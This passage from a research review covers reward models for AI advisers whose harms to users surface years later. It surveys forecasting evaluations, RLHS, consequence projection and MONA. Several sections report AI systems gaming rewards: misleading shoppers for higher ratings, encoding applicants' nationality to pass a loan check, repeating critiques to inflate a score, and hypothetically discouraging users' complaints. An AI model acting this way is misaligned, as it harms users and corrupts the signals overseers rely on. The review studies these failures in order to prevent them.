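A subtler leak comes from using only resolved questions. If a question asks whether something will happen before next year and it has already resolved, the event has probably happened. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in 2025 by testing only on questions originally due to close by the time they built the data set. The same bias arises when the AI adviser's developer drops unharmed users whose five years are not yet up.

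Even small leaks of later information can matter when forecasters' scores are close. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI has matched top human forecasters, describes a system that scored 0.108 on past questions, against 0.111 for the humans (lower is better). The system's developers estimated that 1.65% of its search results leaked later information. If leaks had let the system answer 3% of the questions perfectly, they would account for the whole difference.

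The safest test uses questions that nobody can answer yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that also trains on such questions, making forecasts and receiving the reward once the questions resolve. This prevents outcomes from leaking but reintroduces the delay that training on resolved events avoids.

### Few distant questions and fewer rare ones

The forecasts in *Future-as-Label* cover periods from days to several weeks, and those by Afifi and colleagues cover 7 to 90 days. Ye and colleagues compared a model trained on forecasts from several dates per event with one trained on a single date per event. Using several dates improved the Brier score by 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of the outcome and by 0.072 for those made more than 14 days before it. The larger benefit for earlier forecasts is encouraging, but the whole experiment, from the release of the base model to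 the last test question, covered about ten months.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues tested longer-range forecasts, for events up to 2028, by checking whether they contradicted each other. For example, an event can't be less likely to happen by 2028 than by 2027. Training reduced such inconsistencies by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong. A model that gives a harm a 1% chance by 2027 and 2% by 2028 passes the check even if the true probabilities are 10% and 20%.

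Rare events are mostly missing from these studies. Afifi and colleagues excluded every question that the market had priced below 10% or above 90%. The base rate in the Metaculus tournament was 18.8%, compared with 0.1% for the AI adviser's harms. Even if all 1,265 test questions in the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues had concerned 1-in-1,000 events, only about one would have happened.

### How forecasters compare with people now

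The main public comparison between language models and human forecasters is ForecastBench, whose questions cover unresolved events taken from prediction markets and from data series such as share prices. Its human standard is the median forecast of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Earlier in 2026, superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 in Brier score, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

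That comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, extrapolated to newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objects to this in *Not So Fast*. A different problem, raised by Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*, is that entrants see the market price. None of the 527 entrants that ForecastBench had tested by August did better than the price they were shown, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

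In Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The difference was far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

Very little of this progress can be confidently credited to outcome training. Cassi AI, which led ForecastBench in July, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Mantic's system beat most professional forecasters in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025 without fine-tuning. Strong general models with good research tools evidently achieve most of the gains without outcome training, which has mainly helped smaller models catch up.

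The developer of the AI adviser would need a conditional forecast of how likely a user is to be in serious debt if the chatbot recommends a loan, compared with if it doesn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

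Even a correct conditional forecast may not measure the effect of the advice, because people who ask about loans may already be in financial trouble. To measure how well AI systems predict effects, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can restart from a saved point with one decision changed.

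## How could a reward model learn about harms that appear late?

The AI adviser's developer needs a score for every reply, which should reflect how the reply affects the user over several years. Researchers have proposed four sources for the missing information about these effects.

| Source | What the score depends on | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | What happened to real users | Anything that hasn't happened yet |
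| Simulated hindsight | A rating from someone who has seen a simulated outcome | Harms the simulator leaves out |
| Projected events | A language model's account of what could follow | Unlikely events |
| An overseer's forecast | How useful a step looks in advance | Anything the overseer doesn't foresee |

Of the four approaches, only waiting for the harm to appear adds new evidence about the world, since the other three draw on what a model or a person already knows. Turtel and colleagues similarly point out that a language model judging another model's outputs re-examines the same information, whereas the outcome of an event provides new information.

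### Waiting for outcomes and revising old rewards

A developer could give each reply a provisional reward and revise it as outcomes become known. Suppose the penalty for a harm is 1, and a survival model estimates that a reply has a five-year risk of 0.3%, spread evenly over that time. The reply starts with a penalty of 0.003. After three years, the penalty is 1 for users who have been harmed and 0.0012 for the rest, whose remaining risk is about 0.12%.

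Relabelling changes the average reward only where the forecast was wrong. If the forecast was right, these revisions cancel out, so the average penalty is still 0.003, although 0.18% of users have come to harm by then. If the true five-year risk was 0.9%, the average penalty rises to 0.0066, and to about 0.009 once the developer refits the survival model.

The adviser can train on provisional rewards immediately. Even after the developer has replaced the adviser, the reward model can apply later corrections to new replies that resemble the old ones.

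In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, Carlsmith considers rewarding a system for short-term behaviour that seems likely to produce good long-term results. This is noisier than rewarding the results themselves. For example, an evaluator might see that a plan will probably make a company successful in three years but miss that it will also harm other people. Carlsmith worries that such training could give the system long-term goals that the developer didn't intend and couldn't detect.

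*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on training with late outcomes. In its experiments, language models bought fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 simulated days. In some versions of the simulation, customers who received short deliveries ordered less in the following weeks. Training a model on a daily restocking score raised that score but lowered the 90-day profit.

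Models that noticed a delayed harm rarely acted on it in time. Customers reacted to short deliveries in 323 runs by nine leading models. In 69 of those runs, the model wrote that its own shortfalls had caused the fall in orders, but it also protected all its customers within three days of writing this in only 12. An adviser could similarly know that a loan is dangerous and still recommend it.

Bansal and colleagues then trained a 27-billion-parameter model on final outcomes. They restored a saved morning from late in an earlier run, had the model continue from there four times, and rewarded each continuation that ended with more profit than the original run. On a business it had never seen, the trained model withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times per run, compared with 5.8 for the untrained version. It lost more than $10,000 in one of 12 runs, down from three. Average profit rose by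 $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the increase could be chance. The model recognised hidden demand about as often as before (85.6% of the time, up from 84.7%), so training seems to have changed its actions more than its understanding.

The researchers also tried rewards measured in dollars, but a crashed run could count as a $65,000 loss. This made the other runs in the same group look excellent by comparison, even when they had earned $3,000 less than the original. The yes-or-no reward avoided this problem, but it treats a ruinous result the same as a slightly disappointing one. A reward model for rare, severe harms needs to tell those apart without letting one disaster distort the scores of other outcomes.

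The experiment is a weak guide to waiting for outcomes in the real world, because the outcome came at most 30 simulated days after the restored morning and the researchers could replay that morning in the simulator as often as they liked.

### Showing the evaluator a simulated outcome

Someone who rates a conversation has to guess how things will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. A shopping assistant that exaggerates a television's features may get a high rating from a customer who later regrets the purchase. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by showing the evaluator an outcome before asking for a rating.

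In an ordinary rating, the expected benefit depends on what the user believes after the conversation, which the chatbot's claims can change. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it depends on the information available to a separate world model, a language model that generates outcomes. The chatbot's claims don't change that information if the developer keeps them out of the world model's prompt.

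Training starts with a simulated customer who asks the chatbot about three products and then buys one or none of them. A world model determines the result, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed. A simulated evaluator compares two such episodes, including their outcomes, and the chatbot trains on the resulting preferences. In the main experiments, one large language model acted as customer, evaluator and world model, and each of the three tasks (shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course) used 10,000 training comparisons.

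Liang and colleagues measured the customer's actual benefit on a scale from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. The score for a suitable product is the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so paying twice the lowest price scores 0.5. In the shopping task, as a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, its ratings rose steadily while the customer's benefit fell below zero.

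The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, 20 in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the chatbot on a five-point scale. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Chatbot trained with | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Actual benefit | Regret rate |
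|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

On average, people who used the first chatbot did worse than if they had bought nothing. A developer who looked only at the first column would miss this, because the chatbots barely differ there. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with actual benefit for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the first one.

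Training with hindsight also helped somewhat outside shopping. On tests for invented facts, the version trained with hindsight scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate ratings.

This is good evidence that hindsight discourages a chatbot from lying about facts that someone can check. It is much weaker evidence that hindsight helps with slow harms, because the outcome was already in a product table and nobody had to predict whether the television would break after four years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

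Comparing single simulated futures also teaches a reward model little about rare harms. Suppose one reply has a 0.1% risk of causing harm within five years and another has a 0.3% risk, and the world model simulates one future for each. In 99.6% of pairs, neither future contains a harm. If the evaluator breaks ties at random, the safer reply wins about 50.1% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.004 between the two scores in a standard reward model. If 55% of evaluators preferred the politer reply, the gap would be 0.2, fifty times as large. For rare harms, it would probably be better to give the evaluator an estimated probability than a single simulated future.

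### Projecting the effects of advice through society

Some advice harms people who weren't in the conversation. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to project what could happen if someone acted on a chatbot's reply. The model lists events that the reply could cause, then events that those could cause, and so on. It rates each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and labels its time frame as days, months or years.

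The method picks out the most likely and severe events, identifies the groups each would affect, and generates comments from those groups' points of view. The original chatbot then rewrites its reply using these comments. The developer can also train the chatbot to prefer the rewritten replies, so it doesn't need to run the projection every time.

Sun and colleagues tested this on three existing sets of safety prompts, using GPT-4o to choose the safer of two replies. They compared their method with one in which several copies of a model debate the answer. Theirs won 92% of comparisons on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, 76% on SafeRLHF, and 54% on WildGuardMix, which includes long stories that disguise a harmful request. Most of these prompts test whether a chatbot will help with something obviously wrong, so the results provide little evidence about delayed harm.

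The researchers therefore wrote 100 new prompts, on subjects such as education, work and relationships, that look harmless but could lead to harm if someone followed the reply. The projection method was over 20% better than the alternatives at recognising which prompts could cause indirect harm. However, human annotators labelled the prompts using their own knowledge and a language model's suggestions of possible long-term consequences. None of the labels came from following people for years, so the test measures whether a method can find harms that a language model or a person can already imagine.

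In another example, a car engineer asked for help with software that detects emissions tests and temporarily changes how the engine runs. The first reply explained how to do it. The projected events included an official investigation and a public outcry, and the revised reply advised against the plan. The scenario closely follows the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. The researchers removed names and dates from the prompt, but the model had almost certainly read about the scandal during pretraining, so the example shows recall at least as much as foresight.

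Better projections also don't guarantee better advice. In one case, someone planning to rob a shop asked how long a cousin should wait in the car. The method generated sensible objections from several groups, and the revised reply urged the user to reconsider but still recommended keeping the wait as short as possible. The wholesale models had a similar gap between identifying a problem and acting on it. Training may help close this gap. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* reports that fine-tuning on examples of reasoning about consequences made models more resistant to disguised harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones.

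The method's main weakness for the AI adviser is how it treats improbable events. The search ends when every new event is unlikely, and the ranking that follows favours likely ones, so a harm to 1 user in 1,000 would probably never reach the chatbot. The labels also can't distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.3%, and Sun and colleagues say that realistic probabilities would be hard to obtain. Of the mistakes they examined in the projections, 71.6% involved an event that didn't plausibly follow from its supposed cause.

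The method seems more useful for deciding which harms to look for. A developer could run it on thousands of replies, collect the kinds of harm it suggests, and then measure how often each one happens to users.

### Rewarding an overseer's forecast

If a reward depends on what happens later, the system has a reason to influence whatever the developer measures. An adviser that gets credit for next year's survey answers could learn to discourage users from blaming it for their losses. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that incentive by training the system to care only about the reward for its current step. Instead of the full return from an action a in a state s, MONA maximises

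rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can think years ahead, but the estimate must not use the action's real consequences.

In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only the rewritten version. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe applicants of some nationalities more negatively, which allowed it to reject them in the second step. With MONA, the rewriting step received no credit for the decision, and the model didn't learn to do this. It scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

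The trick returned when the overseer's estimate came from running a frozen copy of the model to the end and checking the result. Farquhar and colleagues therefore argue against feedback based on hindsight, including RLHS. They would rather use foresight and find other ways to prevent misleading replies. But MONA does not prevent a single reply from misleading the user, which is the problem RLHS addresses. Much of the adviser's harm would probably come from single replies, such as a recommendation to borrow.

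Training with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have scored it badly, so MONA would probably not have taught it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct most cheating.

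An overseer can't penalise a late harm that nobody foresees, such as the cancer risk from DES in 1960. Asking a stronger forecaster helps only partly. For example, traders in a prediction market might spot a hidden signal in a loan application and correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning it to the overseer.

The quality of the forecast matters too. In a small grid game, MONA still worked when the researchers added some noise to the overseer's estimates, but with a lot of noise the system had to look further ahead to perform well. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated that game with approval learned from data. It confirmed that MONA avoided the cheating that ordinary training produced, but MONA performed worse with learned approval than with an ideal overseer.

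### Why a low predicted risk can mislead

A harm predictor could be perfectly accurate and still be a bad reward model. The classic example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the project's models learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than average.

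*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) explains that patients with asthma really did die less often, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment was so effective. The prediction of low risk was correct for patients who received that care, but a hospital that used it to send asthma patients home would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

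The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. Although they could have corrected the asthma error, they worried that a network might contain similar errors that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more readable model to data on 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom had died. The asthma pattern appeared again in this model. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, perhaps for the same reason.

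A reward model needs to know how much a reply changes the user's risk. Let Y(a) be 1 if a user with features x would come to harm after reply a, and 0 if not. The effect of choosing a instead of b is

P(Y(a) = 1 | x) − P(Y(b) = 1 | x)

Each user receives only one reply, so the data never show both halves of this comparison for the same person.

Suppose the adviser refers 90% of users in financial distress and 5% of other users to a debt counsellor, and that a referral halves the risk for any user who gets one.

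| Users | Number | Expected harms | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distress, referred | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |
| In distress, not referred | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Others, referred | 4,500 | 0.9 | 0.02% |
| Others, not referred | 85,500 | 34.2 | 0.04% |

Overall, 0.34% of referred users come to harm, compared with 0.05% of those who weren't referred. A reward model that predicted harm from the reply alone would rate referrals as almost seven times as dangerous as other replies, and training on its scores would teach the adviser to stop referring users.

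If the developer knows who was in distress, weighting can correct this. The developer weights each user by 1 divided by the chance of that user getting the reply they got. A referred user in distress gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and a referred user from the other group gets 1/0.05, or 20. The weighted risks are 0.068% with a referral and 0.136% without, so referrals halve the risk.

This correction assumes that the data include everything that influences both the choice of reply and the risk of harm, and that every kind of user has some chance of getting each reply. If the adviser had referred everyone in distress, there would be no data on what happens to such users without a referral. Pretrained features may be particularly valuable here, because a language model can probably recognise financial distress from a conversation without any examples of harmed users. The developer can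 then adjust for distress even when harms are too few to show that it matters.

Randomisation makes the first assumption unnecessary. Within groups of similar conversations, the developer can randomly choose which of two replies each user receives and record the probability of each. Unknown differences between users then balance out on average. Detecting a difference between risks of 0.1% and 0.3% at twice its standard error would take about 4,000 users per reply, while detecting one between 0.1% and 0.15% would take about 40,000. Bias could return if people drop out before the five years are up.

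Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually wrong to randomise patients' care just to collect better data. Similarly, a developer can reasonably randomise between two replies that experts consider equally good, but not between a sensible reply and one they believe is dangerous. For known dangers, the developer therefore has to rely on experts or past data.

### How training moves replies away from the data

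A harm predictor learns from the replies that an earlier adviser happened to give. Training then favours replies with low predicted harm, which may include replies whose risk the predictor underestimates.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the old adviser's replies recommends an unusual kind of loan with a true risk of 2%. Among 100,000 users, about 100 receive that recommendation and two come to harm, too few for the predictor to learn the pattern. The predictor estimates the loan's risk at 0.05%, compared with 0.1% for other replies, but its average error on the old data is negligible because the loan is so rare. If training makes the loan half of all recommendations, predicted harms fall from about 100 to 75, while actual harms rise to about 1,050.

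Training against other learned scores has gone wrong in a similar way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for writing critiques similar to people's. Late in training, it began to repeat the same critiques, which raised that reward while a separate reward for its final results fell. The researchers noticed during the same training run because they could measure the results immediately. A developer who had to wait five years for results would see only the rising reward in the meantime.

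A simulator can cause the same problem by leaving something out. If simulated futures end after three years, a loan with low payments for three years and a huge one in the fourth will look better than a loan with honest terms. Training then makes the adviser recommend such loans more often because those recommendations score well, even if the adviser doesn't know about the gap.

Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the world model's errors, since its replies don't affect those errors. Farquhar and colleagues add that training in a simulator gives a system no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks. Both points seem right, but the training still wouldn't penalise a harm that is missing from the simulation.

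Developers can at least check how far a new model's replies have moved from the old model's. Williams (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that simulated deployments, even ones based on public chat data, help predict how often a model will misbehave in real use. The same kind of simulation could show that a new adviser recommends unusual loans 500 times as often as the old one. The developer would then know where the harm predictor has too little data to be trusted, though not what happens to the borrowers.

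### A possible combined design

The evidence suggests a reward model that combines several of these methods. What follows is an inference from separate results, not a system that anyone has tested. For a user with features x and a reply a, the score could be

approval(x, a) − Σₖ cₖFₖ(x, a) − allowance(x, a)

Here approval is an ordinary judgement of the reply by people or by a model following written principles. Fₖ is the estimated probability of harm of type k within five years, and cₖ is how bad that harm would be. The allowance covers dangers that there is too little data to measure.

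The estimates would start from a pretrained language model's features of the conversation and the reply. Data from 50 harmed users could support fitting only a few new weights, so the developer would keep most of the model fixed. Splitting those users across five types of harm would leave about ten for each type, so the types could share most of their weights and have separate baselines.

The reward model would have a separate time-to-event output for each type of harm, fitted with the censored likelihood, because some harms appear much sooner than others. The developer would randomise some choices between acceptable replies and use them to check that Fₖ measures the effect of a reply. When two replies to the same user are compared, any part of the risk that doesn't depend on the reply cancels out.

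The first of the allowance's two parts would cover severity. With the earlier figures for losses above $10,000, a shape of 0.2 implies an average loss of $22,500. Fifty cases are too few to rule out a shape of about 0.53, which implies an average of about $31,000. Using the higher average would raise the estimated cost of each such harm by about 40%.

The other part of the penalty covers unfamiliar replies. If 10,000 users received one kind of advice and none came to harm during follow-up, the upper limit on the risk over that period is about 0.037%. If only 100 users received it, the limit is about 3.7%. Penalizing the adviser for some of this uncertainty would discourage it from suddenly switching to recommending the unusual loan. But penalizing it for all of the uncertainty would also prevent it from ever trying better advice, so the developer would have to choose a fraction and test new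 advice on small groups.

The developer would update the labels on a schedule, perhaps after three months, one year, three years and five years. Each time, they would contact a random sample of users, including some who had left, then refit the harm estimates and rescore old replies. Projected events could suggest new types of harm to ask about.

This relabelling brings back part of the problem that MONA is meant to avoid, because rewards now depend on outcomes. The incentive is probably weaker than in the loan experiment, since one conversation hardly affects the fitted weights. But if the adviser developed a general habit of discouraging complaints, measured harm would fall and the habit would earn a higher score. Someone should therefore review changes to the harm model before using it for training. This review is easier with a few readable weights than with a fully retrained network.

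People also have to set the costs cₖ. Approval scores come from preferences and have no natural unit, so the data don't show how much politeness or convenience would justify a 0.2-percentage-point increase in the share of users who fall into serious debt. Until the first cases of a new harm appear, the only protections against it are the approval score, the allowance and whatever the pretrained model has learned about similar harms.

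Researchers could run a first test in a replayable simulator like the one Bansal and colleagues built. They would need to add a harm that affects about 1 in 1,000 cases and hide its cause from whoever designs the reward model.
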